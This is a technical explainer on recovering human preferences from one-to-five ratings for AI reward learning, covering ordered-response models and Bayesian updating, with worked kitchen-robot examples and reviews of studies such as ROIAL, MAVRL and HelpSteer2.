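# Inferring What a Rater Wants from One-to-Five Ratings of AI Behaviour

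## What is rated, and what it means to recover a preference

People often judge an AI system by scoring its behaviour on a short scale, most commonly from one to five. The system may be a robot that has just finished a chore, or a language model (a program that generates text) that has just answered a question. Developers use these scores to compare systems and to train them to behave more often in ways that people rate highly. But each score covers only one thing the system did, and the system will go on to do many things that nobody has rated. Training therefore requires a method for inferring from the scores what the rater wants. Researchers call this kind of inference reward learning.

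### A robot, a table and a 4

A household robot clears the kitchen table after dinner. It takes four minutes instead of the usual ten, but it breaks a cup. Its owner gives it a 4 out of 5. She may care mostly about speed and have taken off a point for the cup. Or she may care far more about breakages than speed, but rate generously and save 1s and 2s for disasters. Tomorrow the robot will again have to choose between working quickly and working gently, and the right choice depends on which explanation is true.

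A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of situations the robot was in and actions it took over the whole run. The *outcome* is the state at the end, judged apart from how the robot got there. Here it is a clear table and a broken cup. A *rating* is a level on a short ordered scale that a person gives to one item, such as three stars out of five. A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two items is better.

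Ratings of a single answer and comparisons of two answers can both use a five-point scale. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from human judgements, gives a scale for rating one answer: 5 is excellent, 3 is acceptable but nothing special, and 1 is incorrect or unhelpful. He also gives a scale for comparing two answers, A and B, on which 1 means that A is much better, 3 is a tie, and 5 means that B is much better. A 4 on the second scale is a *graded comparison*. It means that B is better than A by some margin, but B could still be a very bad answer.

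A *reward function* gives each step of a trajectory a number for how good it is. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, though some methods give later rewards less weight. Suppose the owner's reward function gives 12 points for a cleared table and subtracts points for each minute and each breakage. If she mostly values speed, it subtracts 1 point per minute and 2 per breakage. If she mostly values care, it subtracts half a point per minute and 8 per breakage.

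| Owner | Fast run: 4 minutes, one cup broken | Slow run: 10 minutes, nothing broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cares mostly about speed | 12 − 4 − 2 = 6 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Cares mostly about care | 12 − 2 − 8 = 2 | 12 − 5 = 7 |

These numbers stand for the owner's *latent utility*, the unobserved, continuous value that an item has for her before she turns it into a rating. Work on rated trajectories usually equates a trajectory's latent utility with its return under the rater's own reward function, and this section does the same. Her *cut-points* are the values at which she moves from one level of the scale to the next. Her 4 for the fast run fits the top row of the table if a return of 6 falls between her cut-points for a 4, and it fits the bottom row if a return of 2 does. A rating of the slow run could help show which row is right. If she rates both evenings by the same standard, a 5 would suggest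 that she prefers care, and a 3 that she prefers speed. A second 4 would not help distinguish the two.

### Why people collect ratings

Comparing the two runs would have separated the two owners at once, so the use of ratings needs some defence. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued for them in robot control. Their method shows a person one run at a time and asks for a level, for instance one of five from "very bad" to "very good". Ten runs need ten ratings but form forty-five pairs, though no sensible procedure would ask about every pair. A comparison also yields at most one bit of information, while a five-level rating can yield up to about 2.3 bits if the rater uses all the levels equally often. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, infer that comparisons may take more human time for the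 same result, and White and colleagues' participants found ratings less demanding.

Ratings also let a person show that two runs are both far from what they want, by giving each a 1. A person who can only compare the runs can pick the less bad one or call it a tie, but can't answer, in White and colleagues' words, "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" An algorithm that learns only from comparisons may settle on the best of several bad behaviours, with no sign of how far it still is from what the person wants.

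Unlike a comparison, a rating requires the rater to keep a standard in mind from one item to the next. Developers of language models have mostly avoided this requirement. Lambert describes training on relative orderings as the common practice, with ratings often kept as a side record.

### Five things that recovery can mean

"Recovering the preference" can mean any of five things, from weakest to strongest: predicting the rater's next rating, ordering the items already seen, ordering new items, knowing how much better one item is than another, and choosing well under risk. When people disagree about whether ratings reveal what people want, they often differ only in which of these they mean.

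Predicting the next rating can be very easy. If the owner gives a 4 on nine evenings out of ten, a program that always answers "4" is right 90% of the time, but it cannot rank any two evenings by her preference. A program could also rank her runs perfectly and still mispredict her ratings, because it has not located her cut-points between one rating and the next.

A method orders the items already seen when its reward function gives every run rated 4 a higher return than every run rated 3, and so on down the scale. Runs with the same rating stay unordered. Many reward functions can meet this condition. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions their training method allows are exactly those that preserve the order of the rated runs, and that narrowing this set further requires extra assumptions.

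The reward functions in that set may disagree about new behaviour. Suppose the robot started out slow and clumsy, and each later run was faster and broke less. A reward function based on speed and one based on care would put all these early runs in the same order. They would disagree only when the robot was fast and broke a cup. The same problem arises with language models. Developers commonly train them with a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good people would find an output, and check the reward model by counting how many pairs of outputs in a test set it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, caution that this count can mislead when the language model being trained produces outputs unlike those in the test set.

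A method that also orders new items correctly may still be unable to weigh a gain in one place against a loss in another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two language models answering three questions. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100 units to the user, and Model B is a little more polished on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins on two of the three questions, although A is far better overall. They prove that no procedure that receives only the order of answers to each question can always select the most preferred model. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model can also rank every pair correctly and yet give nearly equal scores to the outputs that the language model is likely to produce. Training is then very slow, and a much less accurate reward model can do better.

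The psychologist S. S. Stevens supplied the standard terms for this distinction between order and amount in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). A scale is *ordinal* if only the order of its numbers is meaningful. His example is the hardness scale for minerals, where any other numbers that kept the minerals in the same order would work as well. On an *interval* scale, equal differences also stand for equal amounts. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. The zero and the unit are still conventions, so one can convert to Fahrenheit by multiplying by one constant and adding another, and 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

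A consistent rater's one-to-five ratings are at least ordinal. They are also interval if every step is the same size, so that going from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as going from 4 to 5. If one robot earns two 3s and another earns a 1 and a 5, their averages are equal. But if going from 1 to 3 avoids a disaster and going from 3 to 5 adds only a nicety, the owner is better off with the first robot. As Stevens noted, averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal. Whitfill and Slocum object to rating scales because 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than 5 out of 5. That is true, but such ratios require a true zero, which Celsius also lacks, and weighing gains against losses requires only comparable differences.

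Choosing well under risk is harder still, and a robot in a kitchen has to do it constantly because it never knows beforehand whether a cup will slip. To the care-minded owner, a fast run that breaks nothing is worth 12 − 2 = 10, the slow run 7, and the fast run with a broken cup 2. If hurrying breaks a cup with probability *p*, its expected return is 10 − 8*p*, which beats the slow run only when *p* is below 3/8. If the slow run were worth 3 instead of 7, hurrying would be better until *p* reached 7/8. So when a breakage is as likely as not, the slow run is better under the first reward function and hurrying is better under the second, even though both rank the three runs in the same order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reach the same conclusion in general, showing that even error-free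 comparisons hold too little information to find the best way of acting where chance plays a part.

The sizes of the gaps were enough in this calculation because it assumed that the owner wants the highest average. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) uses an example about oranges to separate strength of preference from attitude to risk. A person is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin toss for eight or none. The toss is worth four oranges on average, so the usual definition makes him risk-averse. But going from none to three may please him exactly as much as going from three to eight. Three oranges then lie halfway in value between none and eight, and his indifference comes from how he values oranges, with no dislike of risk. A second person could value oranges identically and still accept two for certain to avoid the toss. Dyer and Sarin cite John Harsanyi,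 who held that choices between gambles should depend on strength of preference alone, and Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn, who rejected this idea. Anyone who derives risky choices from ratings has either taken Harsanyi's side or added an assumption about the rater's attitude to risk.

### What more data could settle

Collecting more ratings will eventually close some of these gaps, but not others. A feature of a preference is *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it, given the model's assumptions. Skalse and colleagues study the opposite case, in which several reward functions fit equally well no matter how much data there is.

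The ambiguity that ratings leave about the reward function is often harmless. If every reward and every cut-point were doubled, the owner would give the same ratings and want the same things done. Skalse and colleagues therefore count the ambiguity as a problem only if it changes the result when the reward function is used as intended.

The use can change, however. Suppose all the cups in the owner's kitchen are steel. Even a million rated runs would not show how much she minds a broken cup, since none ever breaks. Skalse and colleagues show that even if a rater could report the exact return of every run, the rewards for steps that cannot occur would remain completely undetermined. This does not matter in that kitchen, but it does when the robot moves to a house with glass cups.

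Identifiability also assumes that the rater has a definite preference to identify. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question this assumption, which they find throughout work on fitting AI systems to human values. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which may have no common measure, so a single number for each item can misdescribe even one person's preferences. An owner who has never weighed speed against crockery may have no settled trade-off between them until someone asks her for a score.

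### Four views of what a 4 is worth

In the Bayesian view, the owner has a latent utility for the run. Cut-points divide the utility scale into rating levels, and she reports the level that contains her utility plus some noise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, then turns her ratings into a *posterior*, which assigns a probability to each preference she might have.

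A simpler view treats the 4 as a quantity that one can average with other scores or predict by ordinary regression. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025), for example, uses regression because human ratings may carry a continuous meaning.

Others hold that a 4 means only that the behaviour is better than a 3 and worse than a 5. Kharyal and colleagues take this approach and fit the order of the rated trajectories without constraining the distances between them.

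The sceptical view is that no matter how many ratings there are, they fit several preferences that call for different behaviour. If so, whenever a method returns a single preference, that result depends partly on the method's assumptions.

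## The Bayesian view: a hidden utility cut into five levels

Applying Bayes' rule to the owner's 4 requires knowing how likely she would be to give a 4 if she mostly valued speed, and how likely if she mostly valued care. The *ordered-response model* supplies these probabilities.

### From utility to rating

Let *u* be the run's latent utility to the owner. Her rating also depends on things unrelated to that utility, such as a bad day at work or a moment's inattention. The model combines these into noise, ε, a random number drawn each time she rates. Her four cut-points, in increasing order, are *c*₁ to *c*₄. She gives a 4 when *u* + ε lies between *c*₃ and *c*₄.

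Write F(*x*) for the probability that the noise is at most *x*. The owner gives a rating of *k* or lower when *u* + ε is at most *c*ₖ. That happens when ε is at most *c*ₖ − *u*, which has probability F(*c*ₖ − *u*). Subtracting the probability of a rating of *k* − 1 or lower leaves the probability of exactly *k*:

P(rating = *k*) = F(*c*ₖ − *u*) − F(*c*ₖ₋₁ − *u*)

The lowest level has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit, so *c*₀ is minus infinity and *c*₅ is plus infinity. The five probabilities then add up to 1.

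The shape of F depends on the distribution of the noise, and *Ordinal state‐trait regression for intensive longitudinal data* notes two standard choices. Normally distributed noise gives the *ordered probit* model. Logistic noise, whose bell curve has heavier tails, gives the *ordered logit* model, for which F(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). Heavier tails make an extreme outlier among the ratings less improbable, so it pulls the estimate less.

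Agresti (1999) called the ordered logit the most popular model for ordered responses at the time. He sets the log odds of a rating of *k* or lower equal to *c*ₖ − *u*, so one extra unit of utility multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by about 2.7. Statisticians call this property *proportional odds*, and it limits what the model can represent. Suppose the owner hardly minds broken cups but never gives a 5 to a run that broke one. A breakage then rules out a 5 but hardly affects the rest of her scale, and no single value of *u* can represent both effects.

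These models are older than reward learning. Richard McKelvey and William Zavoina published an ordered probit in 1975, and Peter McCullagh set out the general family in 1980. McCullagh's models use only the order of the levels, so the analyst doesn't have to assign them numerical scores. Albert and Chib's *Bayesian analysis of binary and polychotomous response data* (1993) gave a practical way to compute a posterior for these models.

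### Choosing a zero and a unit

Adding 10 to the utility of every run and to every cut-point leaves each difference *c*ₖ − *u* the same, so the probabilities of the owner's ratings don't change. Doubling the utilities, the cut-points and the noise together also leaves those probabilities the same. The ratings therefore can't determine the zero or the unit of the utility scale, and the analyst has to choose both. Analysts usually give the noise a standard size, which sets the unit, and put one cut-point at zero.

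Jackman, in *Models for Ordered Outcomes*, calls the choice of zero for the first cut-point "highly arbitrary". He explains that programmers fix the first cut-point because every ordered scale has one, however many levels follow. *Young Adults View Smartphone Tracking Technologies for COVID-19 as Acceptable*, a survey from Taiwan, fixes the lowest cut-point at zero for all participants and questions so that answers to different questions share one scale. Jackman also points out that a skilful analyst can make use of the freedom to choose where cut-points are fixed. If the instructions told the owner to give a 4 to any run worth between 5 and 10 euros to her, the analyst could fix the cut-points on either side of 4 at 5 and 10 and read her utilities in euros.

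Without such an anchor, utility is measured in units of the rater's own noise. Two owners with the same tastes would then get different numbers if one concentrated less, and that owner would seem to care less about everything.

### Updating on two ratings

As before, the fast run has a return of 6 for the owner who wants speed and 2 for the owner who wants care, and the slow run has returns of 2 and 7 respectively. Suppose both owners place their cut-points at returns of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the noise is logistic with a scale of 2 points. If we subtract 4 from each return and divide by the noise scale, the cut-points become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the fast run is worth +1 to the owner who wants speed and −1 to the owner who wants care.

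The formula gives the probability of a 4 in each case:

- If she wants speed: F(1.5 − 1) − F(0.5 − 1) = 0.6225 − 0.3775 = 0.245
- If she wants care: F(1.5 + 1) − F(0.5 + 1) = 0.9241 − 0.8176 ≈ 0.107

If the robot's designer thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.245/(0.245 + 0.107), or about 70%, that the owner wants speed. A rating of 5 would have raised it to 83%, while a 3 would have left it at 50%, since either kind of owner gives a 3 with probability 0.195.

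One rating moves the belief so little because the noise is large compared with the bands. Even the owner who wants speed, for whom the fast run's utility is in the middle of the band for a 4, gives it a 4 only a quarter of the time and a 5 more often. With half as much noise, the same 4 would raise the belief to 92%. The shape of the noise matters less, since normal noise with the same standard deviation as the logistic gives 64% instead of 70%.

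Now the owner rates the slow run, which on the new scale is worth −1 if she wants speed and +1.5 if she wants care. We start from the 70% given by the first rating, and the table shows how each possible second rating would change it.

| Rating of the slow run | Probability if she wants speed | Probability if she wants care | Belief in "speed" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.047 | 95% |
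| 2 | 0.245 | 0.072 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.150 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.107 | 0.231 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.500 | 26% |

A second 4 would take the belief almost back to where it started. A 5 for the slow run would instead outweigh the earlier 4 and make care the better guess.

The robot can act on these beliefs while they are still far from certain. After the first 4, a run like the fast one has an expected utility of 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 1 ≈ 0.4, and a slow run has 0.30 × 1.5 − 0.70 × 1 ≈ −0.2, so the robot should hurry. If the slow run then earns a 5, the expected utilities become about −0.5 for a fast run and 0.9 for a slow one, so the robot should slow down.

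Both updates assumed that the cut-points were known and the same under either hypothesis, which leaves out the possibility that the owner is care-minded but rates generously. They also assumed that the noise in the two ratings was independent. If she was in a good mood on both evenings, the second rating is weaker evidence than it appears in the table.

### From the value of a run to a reward function

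A designer usually has to choose among more than two candidate preferences. Suppose the owner's reward function gives 12 points for a cleared table and subtracts *a* points per minute and *b* points per breakage, where *a* and *b* are unknown. The fast run then has a return of 12 − 4*a* − *b*, and the slow run has a return of 12 − 10*a*. Substituting these returns for *u* in the ordered-response formula gives the probability of each rating for any values of *a* and *b*.

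The posterior follows in the same way as before. The designer starts with a *prior*, the probability of each pair of costs before any ratings come in, and multiplies it by the probability that the pair gives to each observed rating:

posterior(*a*, *b*) ∝ prior(*a*, *b*) × P(first rating | *a*, *b*) × P(second rating | *a*, *b*) × …

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all pairs makes the probabilities add up to 1.

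A rating of the fast run is evidence only about 4*a* + *b*, where *a* is the penalty per minute and *b* is the penalty per breakage. The pair *a* = 1, *b* = 6 fits the rating exactly as well as *a* = 2, *b* = 2, so only the prior can favour one over the other. The posterior therefore forms a long ridge, along which a higher *a* goes with a lower *b*. The slow run broke nothing, so its rating is evidence about *a* alone and narrows the range of likely pairs along the ridge. The posterior also predicts the returns of runs that nobody has rated. For example, a six-minute run with one breakage has a return of 12 − 6*a* − *b*, and averaging over the posterior gives both an estimate of that return and a measure of its uncertainty.

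One can freely add the same constant to the value of every whole run, but adding a point to the reward for each minute favours long runs over short ones.

### Computing the posterior

With two unknown weights, a computer can check every pair on a fine grid. With hundreds of weights, or a neural network in place of the formula, the grid has too many points to check. Statisticians then either sample from the posterior or approximate it with a simpler distribution.

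Albert and Chib used a sampling method, the *Gibbs sampler*, which fills in the hidden values that the owner never reported. In the robot's case, it would start from a guess at the costs and cut-points and draw a plausible value of *u* + ε for each run from within the band she reported. Treating those values as known makes the problem an ordinary linear regression, from which it draws new costs. It then moves each cut-point to a random place between the highest value rated below it and the lowest value rated above it. After thousands of rounds, the posterior probability that, say, a breakage has a higher cost than five minutes is approximately the share of draws in which it does.

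*Bayesian variable selection for high-dimensional data with an ordinal response* notes that Albert and Chib gave the weights and cut-points diffuse priors, which hardly favour one value over another, and that their version suits data with more observations than predictors. Researchers in animal breeding soon took up the approach. In *Bayesian inference in threshold models using Gibbs sampling*, Sorensen, Andersen and colleagues found that filling in the hidden values leaves only distributions that are easy to sample from. But the sampler slows down as ratings accumulate, because the gap each cut-point can move in becomes very narrow.

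The *Laplace approximation* avoids sampling. It finds the most probable set of weights, measures the posterior's curvature there, and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature. It works best when the posterior has a single rounded peak. The posterior always has a single peak when returns are linear in the weights, the prior is normal, and the cut-points are fixed.

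*Variational inference* takes a family of simple distributions, often normal ones, and adjusts the parameters to find a member close to the posterior. It does this by maximising the average log-probability of the observed ratings, minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Neural networks are trained with the same kind of optimisation, so the method can handle large models. However, the answer can only be as complicated as the chosen family allows.

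### Early methods without cut-points

The first researchers to learn rewards from scored robot behaviour did not use most of this machinery. In *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014), a human expert rated some of a robot's attempts at grasping objects, and the learning algorithm's progress determined which ones. The resulting reward function also worked for a similar task. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) point out in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* that this function scored each attempt as a whole and did not divide the credit among its steps.

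*Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) infers a reward for each step by assuming that a trajectory's score equals its return plus noise that averages zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and breakages, least squares can estimate the weights from each trajectory's score and feature totals. The paper proves that the expected squared error in the reward then shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of trajectories.

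Their model has no cut-points. In their simulations, the true returns ran from 0 to 10, and they rounded each noisy score to a whole number and treated the rounding error as extra noise. With 100 to 1,000 scored trajectories in randomly generated environments, the loss from acting on the learned reward shrank towards zero. Treating rounding as noise works only if the steps of the scale are equal, as they were by design in these simulations.

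El Asri and colleagues fitted an ordered logit, which is an ordered-response model, to ratings from 1 to 10 of 1,734 conversations between real people and an automated appointment-booking system. The model predicted the ratings from measures such as the length of the conversation, the number of speech-recognition failures and whether the task succeeded. They then used it to score simulated conversations and derived a reward function from those scores by least squares. A system trained on this reward function with 1,500 conversations needed 4.8 turns on average, against 6.5 for a system with hand-written rules, but its measure of task completion was lower, at 0.79 against 0.88. Its predicted satisfaction score was slightly higher, at 8.45 against 8.27, but this is weak evidence that users would have been happier, because the prediction came from the same fitted model that had supplied the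 training scores.

Burchfiel and colleagues used the same regression and derived a limit on how far the learned behaviour can fall short of the best behaviour. If the rated trajectories are varied enough to surround both in the space of features, the shortfall is at most twice the largest scoring error plus twice the largest regression error. Rounding to five equal levels shifts a score by at most half a level, or a tenth of the range of scores, so rounding alone could account for a shortfall of up to a fifth of the range.

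In a simulated test, the loss was about that size. Burchfiel and colleagues divided a satellite photograph into 1,350 squares, gave roads a high reward and trees a low one, and had a program score 30 random routes. When they sorted the scores into five equal levels, the learned behaviour still earned more than 80% of the best possible value. The scores had no other noise, and the rewards depended on only five features.

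### ROIAL: rating how an exoskeleton walks

Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, kept the cut-points and asked real people. Participants wore Atalante, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs and is meant for people with paralysis. Its gait depended on four settings: step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolls sideways and pitches forwards. Combining the available values gave 1,750 gaits. The aim was to estimate how much each person would like every gait, including those they had never tried.

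After each gait, the wearer labelled it very bad, bad, neutral or good. Wearers could also say whether they preferred it to the previous gait. These comparisons can distinguish two gaits that share a label.

Li and colleagues' model is an ordered logit whose latent utility has a *Gaussian process* prior. This prior treats the utilities of all 1,750 gaits as jointly normal, with strong correlations between gaits that have similar settings. A "good" for one gait therefore also raises the estimates for its neighbours. The ordinal part of the model comes from Chu and Ghahramani's *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression* (2005). *Examination of morphological traits of children's faces related to perceptions of cuteness* applies the same model to ratings of faces, where the utility also has no simple formula. Li and colleagues used logistic noise because its heavier tails had improved performance,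 and computed the posterior with a Laplace approximation. They set the cut-points and the amount of noise in advance because estimating them during the experiment would have been slow. As a result, the model could not account for one wearer judging more harshly than another.

The program also chose which gait to try next. For each trial it drew 500 gaits at random and discarded those it predicted, with some allowance for uncertainty, to be very bad. From the rest it picked the gait whose label and comparison would reveal most about the utilities. This favours gaits whose answers the model can't yet predict but the wearer should find easy to judge.

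Three people without disabilities each tried 40 gaits. Li and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first 30 gaits and tested it on the last 10. In most of the 30 test trials, the predicted label was within one level of the wearer's label. They take this as a sign that the estimates are reliable, since the training gaits covered less than 2% of the possible gaits.

Being within one level is a lenient standard, though. On a four-level scale, a program that always predicted "neutral" would meet it unless the wearer said "very bad", and the test left out gaits that the model predicted would be very bad. Li and colleagues also report a correlation between the predicted and actual labels, which is better evidence. In simulations with five levels and a known utility function, the predictions were also usually right or one level off, and they improved with more trials. The posterior combined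 labels with comparisons, so neither result shows how well labels alone would have worked.

The fitted utilities revealed differences between people that a search for each person's single best gait would have missed. All three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvic roll and gaits with the least pelvic pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Step duration and pelvic roll most affected the two experienced wearers' utilities, while pelvic pitch most affected the newcomer's. The study had only one newcomer, so this difference may reflect personal taste rather than experience. Li and colleagues also note that the labels were very noisy and suspect that the labels were influenced by the order of the gaits.

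### MAVRL: ratings alongside other feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) applies the ordered logit to neural-network reward functions. It learns one reward function from up to four kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations of good behaviour, and stops, where a supervisor breaks off a run that has gone badly.

Each kind of feedback has its own formula for how likely it is under a given reward function. For ratings, this is the ordered-response formula with the return in place of *u*, and the cut-points need not be evenly spaced. Multiplying the formulas combines the evidence, so nobody has to set the weight of a rating relative to a demonstration by hand. That weight still depends on the noise assumptions, because feedback assumed to be less noisy has more influence.

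The posterior comes from variational inference. For each situation and action, the network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the reward. Training draws rewards from these distributions, adds them up into returns, and adjusts the network to make the observed feedback more probable while keeping the distributions close to the prior. A second network estimates the total reward that the best behaviour could still earn after each action. This estimate is necessary for demonstrations and stops because they depend on how an action compares with the best alternative.

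Baur and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments. Three are small grids where an agent must reach a goal. One grid has a cliff, one has a trap and one has sparse rewards. In the other three environments, the agent swings up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), balances a pole on a cart (CartPole) or lands a spacecraft (LunarLander). The scores below measure how well an agent did under the true reward after training on the learned one. Random behaviour scores 0, and an agent trained on the true reward scores about 100.

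| Environment | Ratings alone | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations alone | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 41 | 59 | 80 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 59 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 60 | 78 | 47 | 95 |
| Acrobot | 99 | 74 | 100 | 98 |
| CartPole | 100 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 57 | 48 | 116 | 94 |

Ratings alone were enough for Acrobot and CartPole, with 256 ratings each, but did poorly in the grids, where the method had 64. Maps of the learned rewards suggest that this was because the ratings located the goal reliably but gave little information about the squares around it, so an agent might still walk off the cliff on its way to the goal.

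In the grids, ratings also did worse than an equal number of comparisons, even though a five-level rating can carry more information. This may be partly due to how the feedback was simulated. Under Baur and colleagues' formulas, the ratings had about five times as much noise as the comparisons, relative to differences in return per step. On a separate measure of how closely the learned reward function matched the true one, ratings and comparisons scored nearly the same in all three grids.

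All the raters were simulated. Their ratings came from an ordered logit, the same kind of model that the method then fitted, with cut-points placed to divide the runs into five groups of about equal size. The results therefore show how much such a model can recover when its assumptions about the rater are essentially correct. Baur and colleagues leave real human feedback, with its biases and inconsistencies, to future work.

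The combined column also benefits from having more feedback in total. In a second experiment, Baur and colleagues gave every combination the same 64 answers per grid, divided among its kinds of feedback. Ratings alone scored 62, 65 and 59 in the three grids, and all four kinds together scored 62, 53 and 46. Ratings alone had scored 41 in the cliff grid in the first experiment, also with 64 ratings, so differences of this size may be chance. Ratings and demonstrations together scored much higher, with 99 in the cliff grid and 88 in the sparse one, compared with 45 and 61 for demonstrations alone. Demonstrations show a good route but give little information about the rest of the grid, where ratings can help.

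The method did as well as sampling or better in the grids, and it took under 5 seconds where sampling took about 155. Sampling was slow because it had to work out the best behaviour again for each reward function it considered. Demonstrations and stops require that step, but the rating formula needs only the return, so the speed advantage would probably be smaller for ratings alone. Joint inference also clearly beat simply training a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and averaging the results. The averaged models scored 55 in the cliff grid and 47 in the trap grid.

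Baur and colleagues then corrupted the feedback without changing the model's assumptions about it. For ratings, they added a large amount of extra noise to each run's utility before choosing the level. With ratings alone, this lowered the score from 41 to 30 in the cliff grid, from 59 to 30 in the sparse grid and from 60 to 36 in the trap grid. With all four kinds of feedback and only the ratings corrupted, the score was 100 in every grid. Corrupting only the comparisons or only the stops left scores of at least 90. Corrupting only the demonstrations lowered the scores to 38 in the cliff grid, 50 in the sparse grid and 73 in the trap grid. Corrupting all four kinds had a similar effect in the cliff and sparse grids but lowered the trap grid score to 54.

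Baur and colleagues conclude that joint inference compensates for errors in one kind of feedback by drawing on the others. But bad ratings may have done no harm in the cliff and sparse grids because even good ratings had little left to add. Demonstrations and stops together, with no ratings, had already scored 99 in the cliff grid and 100 in the sparse one.

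## The view that ratings can be used as plain numbers

An analyst who treats a 4 as the number four doesn't need cut-points, a noise distribution or a prior. She compares the systems' average ratings. If she wants to know what drives the ratings, she runs an ordinary regression, which picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors. She might find that each broken cup lowers a robot's rating by 0.8 and each extra minute lowers it by 0.1. Anyone with the data can recompute both results without first agreeing on a theory of how people rate.

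### Why plain numbers often work

The ordered-response model itself supplies a good argument for averaging. A rating is 1 plus one point for every cut-point that the run clears, so the expected rating is

E(rating) = 1 + P(rating > 1) + P(rating > 2) + P(rating > 3) + P(rating > 4)

If the cut-points and the noise are the same for every run, all four probabilities rise with latent utility, and so does their sum. With enough ratings, the better run therefore gets the higher average, even if the scale's steps are unequal.

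In the middle of the scale, the average also tracks the size of differences in utility quite well. With the cut-points from the earlier example (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5) and logistic noise, raising a run's utility from 0 to 1 adds 0.74 to its expected rating. Going from 1 to 2 adds 0.59, and going from 2 to 3 adds only 0.37, because no rating is higher than 5. Assuming a straight line therefore causes little error when systems mostly earn 2s, 3s and 4s. *A Happy Probability* (2024), an essay on surveys of people's feelings, argues that researchers should ask how closely such scores measure true amounts, rather than whether they do so exactly.

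Some of the best evidence that people can use a number scale sensibly comes from satisfaction surveys, although many economists distrust them. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used data on tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia, covering 20 to 34 years per country. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital the next. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction score, entered as a plain number, predicted these events better than income, employment, education, marital status and other social variables combined. The margins were mostly small. For moving house in Germany, the score explained 9.1% of the variation and the social variables explained 8.9%.

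The relation was also close to a straight line. In an example from Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting. Each step down the scale raised that chance by roughly the same amount, and Kaiser and Oswald found that allowing for a curve improved the predictions very little. Their main analysis compares each person with their own average, so it does not depend on a 6 meaning the same to everyone.

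But equal steps in the chance of leaving need not be equal steps in satisfaction. If people put off leaving a job until they are miserable, the chance of leaving rises slowly at first and then steeply as satisfaction falls. A straight line between ratings and leaving would then imply that the steps of the rating scale are unequal in satisfaction. The study gives good reason to believe that the numbers carry more information than order alone, but it can't show that a step from 1 to 2 reflects as large a change in satisfaction as a step from 4 to 5.

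### Regression on attribute scores

NVIDIA has built reward models for language models in this way. The guidelines for its first dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), asked people to rate answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from at least three people per answer for the next version, *HelpSteer2*. They recorded the levels as 0 to 4 and published 21,362 rated answers, two for each prompt. Their reward model is a language model with one extra layer that outputs five numbers, and training minimises the squared difference between these numbers and the ratings.

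The largest version ranked 92.0% of pairs correctly on RewardBench, a test of about 3,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. That was the top score in June 2024. Wang and colleagues credit part of this result to regression, because a rating carries more information than a choice between two answers. A separate verbosity score may also help the model separate length from quality.

However, their experiments can't isolate the effect of regression. A smaller model scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF, an older set of comparisons, but the two datasets differ in much more than format. Better data evidently mattered a great deal, since the same model scored only 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which has ratings of the same five attributes. The original had one rater per answer, while for HelpSteer2 the company and its contractor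 discarded about half of the ratings they collected, many of them because raters disagreed.

Regression has a clearer advantage when scores must be comparable across prompts. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, the standard model of comparisons, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Wang and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt doesn't change those differences. A reward model trained on comparisons could therefore give every answer to an easy question ten extra points and fit the data equally well, whereas a regression model has to match ratings on the same 0-to-4 scale for every prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) found that, on the validation part of the original HelpSteer, differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variation in human ratings and 57% of the variation in scores from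 Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a released reward model.

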